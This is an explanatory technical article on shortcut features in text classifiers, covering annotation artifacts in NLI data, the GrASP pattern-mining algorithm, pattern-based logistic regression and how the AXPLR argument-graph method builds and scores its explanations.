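# Whether example-based and argument-based explanations of text classifiers reveal shortcut features

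## What is a shortcut feature, and what would it take for an explanation to reveal one?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter chooses between "spam" and "not spam", and a sentiment classifier chooses between "positive" and "negative". Developers usually train a model on texts that already carry the correct label, rather than writing rules by hand. A learning procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs agree with those labels as often as possible. For a new text, the model gives a probability for each label, and the most probable label is the prediction. To test the classifier, developers usually hold back some of the labelled texts from training and count how many the model gets right.

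Testing a classifier on held-back texts can miss one kind of fault, because those texts come from the same source as the training texts and share its accidental patterns. If nearly all the positive film reviews in a collection mention a certain director, a model can score well by relying on the director's name, and it will score just as well on the held-back reviews. It fails only on texts where the pattern no longer holds. The director's name is then a shortcut feature, a cue that a model relies on because it predicts the label in the training data, though it has no bearing on the task. Explanations of why a model gave a certain output might let people catch shortcuts earlier. Two kinds look suited to this. One points to training examples, and the other presents matched text patterns as arguments for and against the prediction.

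### A correlation in the data, a shortcut in the model

A well-documented case comes from natural language inference, where a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). To build two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), researchers showed premises to crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) shows that the workers used simple strategies. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote, as a contradiction, that she is not taking money for them. Negation is a quick way to contradict a premise, so words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong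 signs of the contradiction label.

Gururangan and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67 per cent right on SNLI and about 53 per cent on MNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives about 35 per cent. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only one should not do this well. Few training examples run against the link between negation and contradiction. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports a training set of 206,175 MNLI pairs in which only 1,521 are entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

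An odds ratio measures the strength of such a link. It is the odds of a label among texts with the cue, divided by the odds among texts without it, so a value of 1 means no association. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), which presents an automated search for shortcuts, reports an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never" and contradiction in MNLI. Its appendix gives the same figure for hypotheses containing any of 21 negation words, including "never", so it is safer to read the figure as applying to the group. In the paper's sample, 53 per cent of pairs with such a word are contradictions, which is odds of about 1.13 to 1. Dividing by 2.86 gives odds of about 0.39 to 1 for the remaining pairs, which means that roughly 28 per cent of them are contradictions.

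The odds ratio describes the dataset, so it doesn't show whether a given model relies on "never". Two models can learn different things from the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT and RoBERTa, two neural language models that researchers often train further for classification, both relied on the negation words. They also looked at pairs where the two sentences contain opposite absolutes, such as "always" in one and "never" in the other. The odds ratio for these pairs was far higher, at 8.05, but only BERT relied on the cue.

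A spurious correlation is an association in the data between a cue and a label that the task does not justify. It becomes a shortcut only when a model uses it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formalizes this distinction. In its definition, some input features are relevant to a task, any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on such a correlation. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that people often refer to spurious correlations, meaning features that are useful in training but unreliable in general, without formally defining them.

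*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes two origins of spurious correlations, using bird photographs as its example. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, so that correlation comes from the world. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, the correlation would come from how the data was collected. The correlation between negation words and labels in MNLI comes in large part from this second origin. Models pick up such cues because training rewards agreement with the labels, regardless of how the model reaches it. They tend to rely on a cue that is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features.

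### When a cue is legitimate

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. If the task is to sort the bird pictures by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's shape is the spurious one. In beer reviews, a remark about smell is good evidence for the aroma rating but poor evidence for the rating of how the beer feels in the mouth.

"Never" is a harder case, because negation does affect whether one sentence contradicts another. The hypothesis "The shop never opens on Sundays" contradicts the premise "The shop opens every day", but replacing "never" with "always" removes the contradiction. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such cases with two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the cue would change the correct label, in texts that have both the cue and the label. The probability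 of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label, in texts that have neither. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts, and concede that on a strict reading this makes nearly every feature of language spurious to some degree.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, and a good model should ignore it. A negation word scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model has to use it together with the rest of the text. For example, the premise "The shop is closed at weekends" entails the hypothesis "The shop never opens on Sundays", and a model that relies on "never" alone will misclassify the pair. Ravuru and Srivastava call negation logically independent of the inference relation. That seems too strong for the word read in its sentence, though it is about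 right for the word's mere presence, whatever the premise. The shortcut is therefore the rule that a hypothesis containing "never" is a contradiction, and an explanation that shows only that the model uses "never" does not reveal that rule.

### Words, style and concepts

Shortcuts need not be single words. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) sorted them into three classes with seven types and planted an example of each in existing datasets. For instance, they planted "honestly" in restaurant reviews by inserting it into every five-star review, half of the three-star reviews and none of the one-star reviews. They then trained models on the altered texts and tested them twice, once with the shortcut distributed as in training and once with the distribution reversed. The table gives the results for BERT. The first five rows come from a dataset of emotional remarks,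 where the "high" label marks the strongest emotion, and the last two come from ratings of how a beer feels in the mouth.

| Class | Type | Planted cue | BERT's accuracy, cue as in training | Accuracy, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Single term | "honestly" goes with high labels | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Occurrence | Synonyms | "honestly", "frankly speaking" and similar phrases go with high labels | 91.0% | 50.2% |
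| Occurrence | Category | naming a country goes with high labels, a city with low | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Style | Register | formal wording goes with high labels, casual with low | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Style | Author | imitation Shakespeare goes with high labels, imitation Hemingway with low | 73.7% | 18.7% |
| Concept | Occurrence | remarks on aroma go with high ratings, on appearance with low | 78.8% | 66.4% |
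| Concept | Correlation | praise of the aroma goes with high ratings | 91.2% | 69.5% |

Larger models of the time mostly had smaller drops in performance, but their scores could still fall sharply. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the register cue in the restaurant reviews, the macro F1 of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, an open model from Meta, fell from 0.646 to 0.395. Macro F1 gives each label equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

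What an explanation can show depends partly on the kind of shortcut. A list of words or word patterns can include "honestly", but there is no obvious way for it to include formality, which is spread over the whole text. At best, the list would show scattered signs of it. Complete training texts might reveal formality better, since readers can at least see the style in them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

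A local explanation explains one prediction, while a global explanation explains a model's general behavior. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) illustrates the difference with a decision tree, a model that applies a branching series of tests. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path that one input follows through it is a local one. A shortcut is a regularity across many texts, so a person will often need several local explanations to notice it.

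An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model did, and plausible if it agrees with human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argued that better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness. They imagined a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful, so they called for judging faithfulness by degree. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding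 of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, adds utility as a separate standard, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, and warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's failures.

When a model uses a shortcut, faithfulness and plausibility conflict. Suppose that a model correctly labels the first shop example a contradiction, but purely because of "never". A faithful explanation would put "never" alone at the top, whereas a person asked to mark the evidence would mark the clash between "every day" and "never opens on Sundays". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often score plausibility by how closely an explanation resembles such human markings. The faithful explanation would score badly on this measure, while an unfaithful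 one that highlights the clash would score well and conceal the shortcut. A faithful explanation of a model that uses a shortcut should therefore look wrong to a person, and an explanation method tuned to look right may remove the evidence of the shortcut.

An explanation that looks wrong is not enough to conclude that the model is at fault, because the explanation itself may be wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found that methods that score the importance of input features could indicate reliance on a spurious signal in models that did not rely on it.

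### Two families of explanation

Example-based explanations use training data to explain why a classifier chose a label. Some estimate influence, which is how the loss on a prediction (the penalty for error that training tries to reduce) would change if one training example had more or less weight. Others show prototypes that represent groups of training texts. A prototype is either a real example or a learned point shown through nearby real examples. For the shop prediction, such a method might return five training pairs labeled contradiction, each with "never" in the hypothesis. The pairs all contain the cue, but the explanation doesn't identify it. The reader has to notice that the pairs share the word, and they may also share other features, such as topic or length.

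Argument-based explanations treat pieces of evidence as arguments for or against a prediction. They draw on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents arguments as items that can support or attack one another. In AXPLR, the method of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, the arguments are text patterns that a simple classifier has matched and weighted, so an explanation can explicitly show a cue such as "never" along with the evidence against it. Argument-based and example-based explanations overlap, since DEAr, an earlier method they describe, uses related training examples as the arguments. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni built AXPLR because plain lists of weighted patterns looked implausible to people, so the conflict between faithfulness and plausibility applies directly to it.

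### Disclosed, recognised, confirmed

Exposing a shortcut involves three stages, and an explanation can help without completing all of them. The first is disclosure, which happens when the cue appears in the explanation. Whether it appears depends on the explanation method, and experimenters can test this without human readers by planting a cue and looking for it in the output. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted word cues in text classifiers, and some of the most popular methods of scoring input words did poorly even on simple cues.

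A reader recognises a shortcut by seeing that the disclosed cue is illegitimate. Most readers would be puzzled to see "honestly" at the top of an explanation for a five-star rating, but not to see "never" at the top of one for a contradiction, because negation does have something to do with contradiction. The explanation of the shop prediction can therefore be entirely faithful, with "never" in first place, and the reader may well accept the cue as legitimate. In that case the explanation passes the first stage, because it discloses the cue, but fails the second, because the reader does not recognise the cue as a shortcut. Prior suspicion matters a good deal. The three kinds of explanation that Adebayo and colleagues tested, including a ranking of training examples, were ineffective when the user did not know beforehand which spurious signal to look for.

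A test confirms a shortcut by showing that the model depends on the cue. The natural test is to edit out the cue without changing the correct label, then measure the change in the model's output, called the removal effect. For example, rewriting the shop hypothesis as "The shop is shut on Sundays" removes "never" but keeps the contradiction, whereas deleting the word leaves "The shop opens on Sundays", which no longer contradicts the premise. If the model's probability for contradiction falls sharply after the rewrite, the model was relying on "never" or on something else the rewrite removed. Ravuru and Srivastava made edits of this kind for their 21 negation words, and the probability of contradiction fell by about 8 percentage points on average.

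## How does a pattern-based text classifier decide, and what do its weights show?

Pattern-based logistic regression (PLR), the classifier that AXPLR explains, checks a text against a fixed list of patterns, adds up the learned weights of the patterns it finds, and turns the total into a probability. Anyone who has the list and the weights can calculate exactly how the output would change if a pattern no longer matched. With a neural model such as BERT, researchers usually have to estimate how much a prediction depends on a cue, for instance by editing the text and running the model again. PLR is therefore a good test case for explanations, although its weights are harder to interpret than they seem.

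### How GrASP learns the patterns

A pattern is a short sequence of conditions on words, with gaps allowed between them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni obtained their patterns with *GrASP*, an algorithm that Shnarch, Levy and colleagues (2017) designed to find claims and evidence in Wikipedia articles. Claims on different topics share few words but often have a similar structure, such as a noun, a verb of expression like "argue" or "suggest", the word "that", a noun related to the topic, and a word that carries sentiment. GrASP looks for such structures and needs a set of texts with one label and a set with the other as input.

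The algorithm first attaches attributes to every word. For "argue", these include the word itself, its part of speech, its grammatical role in the sentence, and its hypernyms, which are more general terms such as "express". Other attributes record whether a word names a person or an organisation, and whether a sentiment lexicon lists it as positive or negative.

GrASP then selects an alphabet, the set of attributes from which it will build patterns. It drops attributes that occur in less than 0.5 per cent of the training texts, ranks the rest by information gain, and keeps the top 100 (in the settings of the 2017 paper). Information gain measures how much the presence or absence of an attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

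information gain = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

Here H is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the labels, where p is a label's share of the texts. With two labels, it is 1 bit when both are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. The second term is the average entropy of the texts with the attribute and the texts without it, weighted by the size of each group. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive. An attribute found in 100 reviews, 90 of them positive, has an information gain of about 0.058 bits. An attribute found in only 10 reviews, all positive, has a gain of about 0.010 bits, so GrASP ranks the common attribute above the rarer but more reliable one.

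Each attribute in the alphabet counts as a pattern of length one. In every later round, GrASP extends its patterns by adding a condition on a further word to the right, or by adding a second condition to the last word, so that "a noun" becomes "a noun related to the topic". It then ranks old and new patterns together by information gain, keeps the best 100, and repeats until the patterns reach a maximum length of five. The search is greedy, meaning that it keeps the best patterns at each step instead of trying all combinations. GrASP therefore can't find an informative combination of two attributes if either was too uninformative on its own to enter the alphabet.

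At both stages, GrASP also discards candidates that overlap too much with one it has already chosen. The limit is a normalised mutual information of 0.5, where 0 means the patterns are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together.

Gaps let a pattern match even when other words come between its parts. For example, a pattern of "nothing" followed by a positive word, with up to two words between them, matches both "nothing delicious" and "Nothing is delicate". In the 2017 experiments, all the parts of a pattern had to fall within a window of ten words. When Shnarch and colleagues used the patterns to rank sentences by how likely they were to be claims, on average 41.7 per cent of the top five were claims, compared with 30.0 per cent with the alphabet alone. The 41.7 per cent figure fell by 7.6 percentage points when they ignored word order and by 10.3 points when they removed the window.

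This procedure does not distinguish legitimate cues from shortcuts. In the film review example, an attribute found in 100 reviews has the same information gain whether it is the word "moving" or a director's name. Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues (2022), whose paper *GrASP* presents a public software library for the algorithm, made use of this to search datasets for artifacts. They ran GrASP on 20,000 SNLI hypotheses, without the premises, and found that 97 per cent of those containing a noun followed by a form of "be" and then "outside" or "outdoors" were labelled as entailment. They also ran it on newsgroup messages, where the task was to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and other religious matters. Of 133 patterns with a precision of at least 75 per cent, they judged 40 irrelevant to the task, including surnames, the word "cheers" and strings of punctuation.

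They then removed every training post that matched one of the 40 patterns and trained a small neural network on the rest. Its accuracy on a separate religion dataset was 72.5 per cent, against 67.4 per cent for a network trained on an equally large sample of the unfiltered posts. These are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of 6 and 3 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the pattern language can evidently express many real artifacts, and a person can identify these artifacts by reading the patterns.

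### From matched patterns to a probability

PLR uses each pattern as a feature with the value 1 if the text matches it and 0 if not. With d patterns, the model computes

z = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where f₁ to f_d are the features, w₁ to w_d their weights, and b the bias, a constant that applies to every text. The total z is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the model predicts the positive class whenever z is 0 or more. Training chooses the weights and the bias to give the correct labels high probability.

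If everything else stays the same, matching a pattern with weight w multiplies the odds of the positive class by e^w. This factor describes the model, unlike the odds ratio for "never" in MNLI, which describes the dataset.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni illustrate the calculation with a sentiment classifier and the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant," which matches four patterns.

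| Pattern | Words matched | Weight | Effect on the odds of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nothing", then a positive word | "nothing better" | −0.9 | × 0.41 |
| "nothing" | "nothing" | −0.4 | × 0.67 |
| a positive word | "better" | 1.2 | × 3.32 |
| "hot", then "sausages" | "hot sausages" | 0.5 | × 1.65 |

With a bias of −0.1, the logit is −0.9 − 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the probability is 0.5744, so the model narrowly predicts "positive".

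### The flat explanation and its flaw

The obvious way to explain this prediction is to list the patterns that contributed most to it, along with the words they matched. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call this a flat logistic regression explanation (FLX). A pattern's contribution is its weight if the model predicted the positive class, and the negative of its weight if the model predicted the negative class. For the sausage sentence, the order is "better" (1.2), "hot sausages" (0.5), "nothing" (−0.4) and "nothing better" (−0.9). A list of the top two would omit "nothing" and "nothing better", which count against the prediction.

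Every number in the list is correct, and together with the bias they add up to the logit. But the order is misleading because "better" matches two patterns. It contributes 1.2 as a positive word and −0.9 for following "nothing", so its net contribution is only 0.3. No edit can remove the 1.2 and keep the −0.9, since every text that contains "nothing" followed by a positive word also contains a positive word.

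Replacing words in the sentence shows that the prediction depends more on "hot sausages" than on "better", although FLX gives "better" more than twice the score. If a neutral word replaces "better", and no other word counts as positive, neither pattern matches and the logit falls to 0, a probability of 0.5. If the name of a dish that matches no pattern replaces "hot sausages", the logit falls to −0.2, the probability falls to 0.45, and the prediction changes to "negative".

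"Nothing better than" is high praise in English, so counting "nothing" as negative is a mistake here, and the model reaches the right label only with the help of the sausage pattern. But naming a dish doesn't express an opinion, and in a real model a weight like this might come from a popular sausage restaurant in the training reviews, which would make the pattern a shortcut. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni don't raise this possibility; they criticize FLX for ignoring the relations between patterns, which AXPLR takes into account. Either way, a person who looks only at the first item in the list sees a reasonable sentiment word.

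### Three trained models

The sausage weights are made up for illustration. For their experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained PLR models on three English datasets: text messages (SMS), Amazon reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery, and genuine and fake hotel reviews. They allowed two gaps in each pattern and an alphabet of 200 attributes. The last column of the table is calculated from the bias and gives the model's output for a text that matches no pattern.

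| Dataset | Positive / negative class | Training / test texts | Patterns | Test accuracy | Bias | Output with no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | spam / not spam | 3,567 / 1,115 | 100 | 0.975 | −5.800 | 0.3% spam |
| Amazon clothes | positive / negative | 3,000 / 10,000 | 100 | 0.836 | −0.2597 | 43.5% positive |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | deceptive / truthful | 1,024 / 320 | 200 | 0.853 | −0.6932 | 33.3% deceptive |

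The accuracy on spam is less impressive than it looks, because nearly 88 per cent of the test messages are not spam. The model missed 23 of the 138 spam messages and wrongly flagged 5 messages that were not spam. For comparison, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained a linear classifier over single words, which reached an accuracy of 0.891 on the hotel reviews. It classified 12 more of the 320 test reviews correctly than PLR did, so using patterns may slightly reduce accuracy there.

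The spam model's bias of 5.800 towards "not spam" is far larger than the other two biases. The rarity of spam doesn't explain this, since spam makes up 13.4 per cent of the collection, which corresponds to a logit of only about −1.9. The model classifies a message as "not spam" unless its patterns add up to more than 5.8 in favour of spam. Messages correctly classified as "not spam" matched, on average, nearly four patterns pointing to spam and only two pointing the other way. The bias decided these cases, but FLX omits it because it lists only patterns. An explanation of a "not spam" prediction can therefore show a couple of minor patterns when the real reason is that the message had too little evidence of spam. Example-based explanations have the same difficulty with classes marked by absent cues.

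### How overlapping patterns share a weight

A second problem comes from the way the model learns its weights. Training penalises the model for giving low probability to the correct label, and usually for having large weights too. The penalty on large weights, called regularisation, discourages the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. A common version adds up the squares of the weights. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained PLR with regularisation.

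Suppose that "honestly" is a shortcut for five-star reviews, and that the model has two patterns for it, one for the exact word and one for its dictionary form. The two match exactly the same texts, so the predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. If that sum is 1.2, the model could give one pattern 1.2 and the other 0, or give each 0.6, and every prediction would be the same. The penalty differs, because

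w₁² + w₂² = (w₁ + w₂)²/2 + (w₁ − w₂)²/2

For a fixed sum, the right-hand side is smallest when the weights are equal. The uneven division costs 1.44 and the even one 0.72, so training settles on 0.6 each. With four identical patterns, each would get 0.3. (Some models penalise the absolute sizes of the weights instead. Every division between 0 and 1.2 then costs the same, and the split is arbitrary.)

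Suppose the model also has a legitimate pattern, such as "would recommend", with a weight of 0.8. If a single pattern contains "honestly", FLX would rank the shortcut first, at 1.2. If two patterns share that weight, "would recommend" ranks first. If four share it, the shortcut appears as several minor items that a short list may omit, even though the model depends on the word just as much. To find the word's total weight, a reader has to add up the weights of all the patterns that stop matching when the word is removed.

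GrASP's overlap filter removes exact duplicates like these but keeps many patterns that partly overlap. For example, if a general pattern matches a fifth of all texts and a more specific one matches half of those, their normalised mutual information is about 0.46 on one common version of the measure. The filter would therefore keep both, although their correlation is 0.67. Overlap was also common in the trained models. An average clothes review matched about 15 patterns, with nearly 13 direct links between a more specific pattern and a more general one. For correctly detected spam, the averages were about 35 patterns and 41 links.

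The filter can also make the model depend on a shortcut. When a legitimate cue and an illegitimate one usually occur together, GrASP keeps whichever has the higher information gain. If it keeps the director's name and drops the praise that goes with it, the model can only use the name, though the weight would at least reveal this dependence.

### Cues that no pattern can name

PLR has access to a text only through its patterns, so its list of weights is a complete account of what it uses directly. But a model can use a property indirectly if several of its patterns correlate with that property. Text length is the simplest example. Each pattern describes a few words that stand close together, so none can express "this review has more than 150 words", but long texts match more patterns than short ones. If the fake reviews in a collection were longer than the genuine ones, training could give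 small positive weights to many common patterns, such as an adjective followed by a noun, and the sum of the matched weights would rise with length. FLX would then list a few ordinary grammatical patterns with small weights, and the list would not include length.

The patterns also miss formality and links between distant sentences. They miss frequency too, since a feature has the value 1 whether its pattern occurs once or ten times. Users of the GrASP library can define their own attributes, so someone who suspected that length was a shortcut could attach the attribute "part of a long text" to every word of a long review. That attribute could then enter the alphabet like any other. But this works only for people who already suspect the shortcut.

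### Other classifiers built from rules

Other readable text classifiers combine their rules differently, which affects where a shortcut might appear. A decision tree follows a single path of tests, so it has no sum to divide among overlapping rules. *Unsupervised Expressive Rules Provide Explainability and Assist Human Experts Grasping New Domains* (Shnarch, Choshen and colleagues, 2020) tested a classifier without weights, which assigns a sentence to a category if it matches at least a set number of selected GrASP-style rules. *ConvTextTM* (Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao, 2022) adapted the Tsetlin machine to sequences of text fragments. This model learns clauses that require certain words to be present and others to be absent, so its explanations, unlike PLR's, can include the absence of a word. Half of the clauses vote for a class and half against it, and the model subtracts the votes against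 from the votes for. Each clause is easy to read on its own, but the ConvTextTM models had between 5,000 and 15,000 clauses, compared with 100 or 200 patterns in PLR. A shortcut word can appear in any number of clauses, and its influence depends on how many of them match and which way they vote. A reader who inspects only a few clauses may therefore badly underestimate that influence.

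## How is an argument-based explanation built from matched patterns?

AXPLR uses the same matched patterns and weights as the flat explanation (FLX), but it adjusts each pattern's score for the patterns that overlap with it. To build the explanation, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni link the matched patterns as arguments in a graph, calculate each argument's strength, relabel the arguments with negative strength, and select which arguments to show. None of this changes the classifier or its prediction.

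### From patterns to a graph of arguments

Each pattern that the text matches becomes an argument for one of the two classes. The sign of the pattern's weight determines the class, and the size of the weight is the argument's base score. In the sausage sentence, the pattern that matches "nothing better" has a weight of −0.9, so it supports "negative" with a base score of 0.9. The pattern that matches "hot sausages" supports "positive" with a base score of 0.5. The bias becomes the default argument, which every graph contains even if the text matches no pattern. Here the bias is −0.1, so the default argument supports "negative" with a base score of 0.1.

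Specificity determines which arguments AXPLR links. One pattern is more specific than another if every text that matches the first also matches the second, but not the other way round. "Nothing" followed by a positive word is more specific than either "nothing" alone or a positive word alone. "Hot sausages" has no such relation to the other three patterns.

This test covers all possible texts, so the links depend on the wording of the patterns, not the data. A director's name and the word "masterpiece" might appear together in almost every review, but AXPLR would not link them, because a review could contain one without the other. Two patterns that match exactly the same texts get no link either, since neither is more specific than the other.

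AXPLR links two patterns only if no other matched pattern lies between them in generality. Suppose that a text also matched "nothing" followed by a positive adjective. That pattern would be linked to "nothing" followed by a positive word, but not directly to a positive word alone, because the middle pattern already connects them. When two arguments are linked, one supports the other if they favour the same class and attacks it if they favour different classes.

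The direction of the links is a separate choice. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni were unsure whether the specific pattern should bear on the general one or the reverse, so they defined both. In the top-down arrangement, specific patterns bear on more general ones, and the most general bear on the default argument. In the bottom-up arrangement, general patterns bear on more specific ones, and the most specific bear on the default argument. The names come from diagrams with the default argument at the top.

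In the top-down graph for the sausage sentence, "nothing better" supports "nothing" and attacks "better", while "nothing", "better" and "hot sausages" directly affect the default argument. In the bottom-up graph, "nothing" supports "nothing better" and "better" attacks it, and only "nothing better" and "hot sausages" directly affect the default argument.

Neither graph can contain a loop, because a chain of ever more specific patterns never returns to its start. A program can therefore calculate the strengths in order, beginning with the arguments that have no supporters or attackers.

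### Calculating the strengths

An argument's strength is its base score, plus a share of the strength of each supporter, minus a share of the strength of each attacker:

strength(a) = base(a) + Σ strength(s) / n(s) − Σ strength(t) / n(t)

The first sum runs over the supporters s of the argument a, and the second over its attackers t. Here n is the number of arguments that a given supporter or attacker supports or attacks, so if there are two, it contributes half its strength to each.

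In the top-down graph, nothing bears on "nothing better" or "hot sausages", so they keep their base scores of 0.9 and 0.5. "Nothing better" bears on two arguments and contributes 0.45 to each calculation:

"nothing": 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85

"better": 1.2 − 0.45 = 0.75

default: 0.1 + 0.85 − 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.3

In the bottom-up graph, "nothing" and "better" keep their base scores, and each bears on one argument only:

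"nothing better": 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.1

default: 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3

| Argument | Class it favours | Base score | Strength, top-down | Strength, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nothing better" | negative | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "nothing" | negative | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.4 |
| "better" | positive | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| "hot sausages" | positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| default | negative | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

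The default argument favours "negative" and has a final strength of −0.3. The logistic function converts this strength to a probability of 0.4256 for "negative", which leaves 0.5744 for "positive", the same probabilities that PLR calculates.

Both arrangements produce the same prediction but explain it differently. In the bottom-up graph, "nothing better" almost cancels out, and "hot sausages" is the strongest argument that directly affects the default. This fits the earlier test, in which replacing "hot sausages" changed the prediction and replacing "better" did not. The top-down graph lowers "better" from 1.2 to 0.75 but still ranks it above "hot sausages", so it only partly corrects the fault in FLX.

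### Why the prediction is always preserved

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prove that the default argument's strength always gives the model's own prediction, whatever the text, weights or arrangement. The reason is easiest to see if strengths carry a sign, positive for the positive class and negative for the negative class. An argument's signed strength is then its weight plus the shares that come in from other arguments, so supporters and attackers no longer need separate treatment.

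Every pattern's argument passes on its entire signed strength in equal parts. Since the graph has no loops and the default argument passes nothing on, all the weights end up at the default argument, each counted once. Their total is the logit, which is 0.3 in the sausage sentence. The published proof reaches the same result by adding the equations for all the arguments. Each pattern's strength cancels because it appears once whole and once as n equal parts with the opposite sign.

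The labels "support" and "attack" add little to the calculation because they only show whether two linked weights have the same sign. Besides the list of weights, AXPLR uses an ordering of the patterns by specificity and a rule for passing strength along that ordering.

### Flipping negative strengths

A negative strength makes the graph hard to read. In the top-down graph, "nothing" supports the default argument, which was initially for the "negative" class, but the model predicts "positive". Taken literally, the graph shows a pattern for the negative class supporting a positive prediction.

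AXPLR therefore flips every argument whose strength is negative. It moves the argument to the other class, reverses the signs of its base score and strength, and relabels its links to match. The default argument in the example now favours "positive" and has a base score of −0.1. "Better" and "hot sausages" support it and "nothing" attacks it, so its strength is −0.1 + 0.75 + 0.5 − 0.85 = 0.3. A further theorem shows that flipping changes only the sign of a strength, not its size.

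Flipping relabels many links. In the bottom-up graphs for clothes reviews, it reduced the average number of attacks from 8.1 to 4.1 and raised the average number of supports from 13.6 to 17.6.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni then checked the graphs against eleven properties from earlier work on argumentation, which describe how strengths should behave for a graph to resemble a sensible debate. Three hold before flipping and nine hold after. The table groups the properties and shows how many are in each group.

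| Property | Number | Before flipping | After flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument with no supporters or attackers keeps its base score | 1 | holds | holds |
| Attackers alone lower an argument's strength, and supporters alone raise it | 2 | fails | holds |
| A strength below the base score implies an attacker, and one above it implies a supporter | 2 | fails | holds |
| Arguments with the same base score, supporters and attackers have the same strength | 1 | holds | holds |
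| An extra attacker lowers the strength, and an extra supporter raises it | 2 | fails | holds |
| A higher base score gives a higher strength, if all else is equal | 1 | holds | holds |
| Stronger attackers lower the strength more, and stronger supporters raise it more | 2 | fails | fails |

Most of the failures before flipping happen because subtracting a negative strength increases the total, so an attacker with a negative strength helps its target. After flipping, all strengths are positive or zero, and AXPLR removes links from any argument with a strength of zero.

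The last two properties fail even then because the division by n can give a weaker attacker more effect on an argument than a stronger one. An attacker with a strength of 0.6 that attacks three arguments subtracts only 0.2 from each, while one with a strength of 0.4 that attacks a single argument subtracts the full 0.4.

These nine properties concern how the numbers in a graph relate to one another, so a graph built from random weights would also have them. They give some reason to expect that people can follow the explanation as a debate, but they don't show that a pattern's strength measures how much the model relies on that pattern.

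### Shallow and deep explanations

The full graph would overwhelm most readers, so AXPLR shows only part of it. A shallow explanation lists the strongest arguments that directly support or attack the default argument, along with each one's pattern, matched words and strength. It can list only the supporting arguments or include the attacking ones too. For the sausage sentence, the bottom-up version gives "hot sausages" (0.5) as evidence for "positive" and "nothing better" (0.1) as evidence against it. The top-down version gives "better" (0.75) and "hot sausages" (0.5) as evidence for "positive" and "nothing" (0.85) as evidence against it.

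A shallow explanation is similar to FLX, but it ranks the patterns by strength instead of weight and leaves out any pattern that is not linked directly to the default argument. If none of the patterns a text matches are related to each other, the graph has no links between patterns and the two explanations are the same. Both omit the bias.

A deep explanation starts with the same list but lets the reader open each item to see its supporters and attackers, then open those in turn until there are no more. The bottom-up version shows specific patterns first and more general ones as the reader opens them. For example, opening "nothing better" would show "nothing" as a supporter and "better" as an attacker. The top-down version starts with the general patterns and moves to the specific ones.

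One published example explains why the model classified a hotel review as fake. The evidence for "deceptive" includes "my" closely followed by "I", and "my" followed by a word for a relative, which matched "My husband". The evidence for "truthful" includes an opening bracket followed by "we", the word "bathroom", and a pattern described as "a type of touch", which matched "reception". A readable pattern like the last one can still be baffling. GrASP takes its more general terms from WordNet, a lexical database, and a reader who doesn't know this is unlikely to guess why a hotel reception counts as a type of touch.

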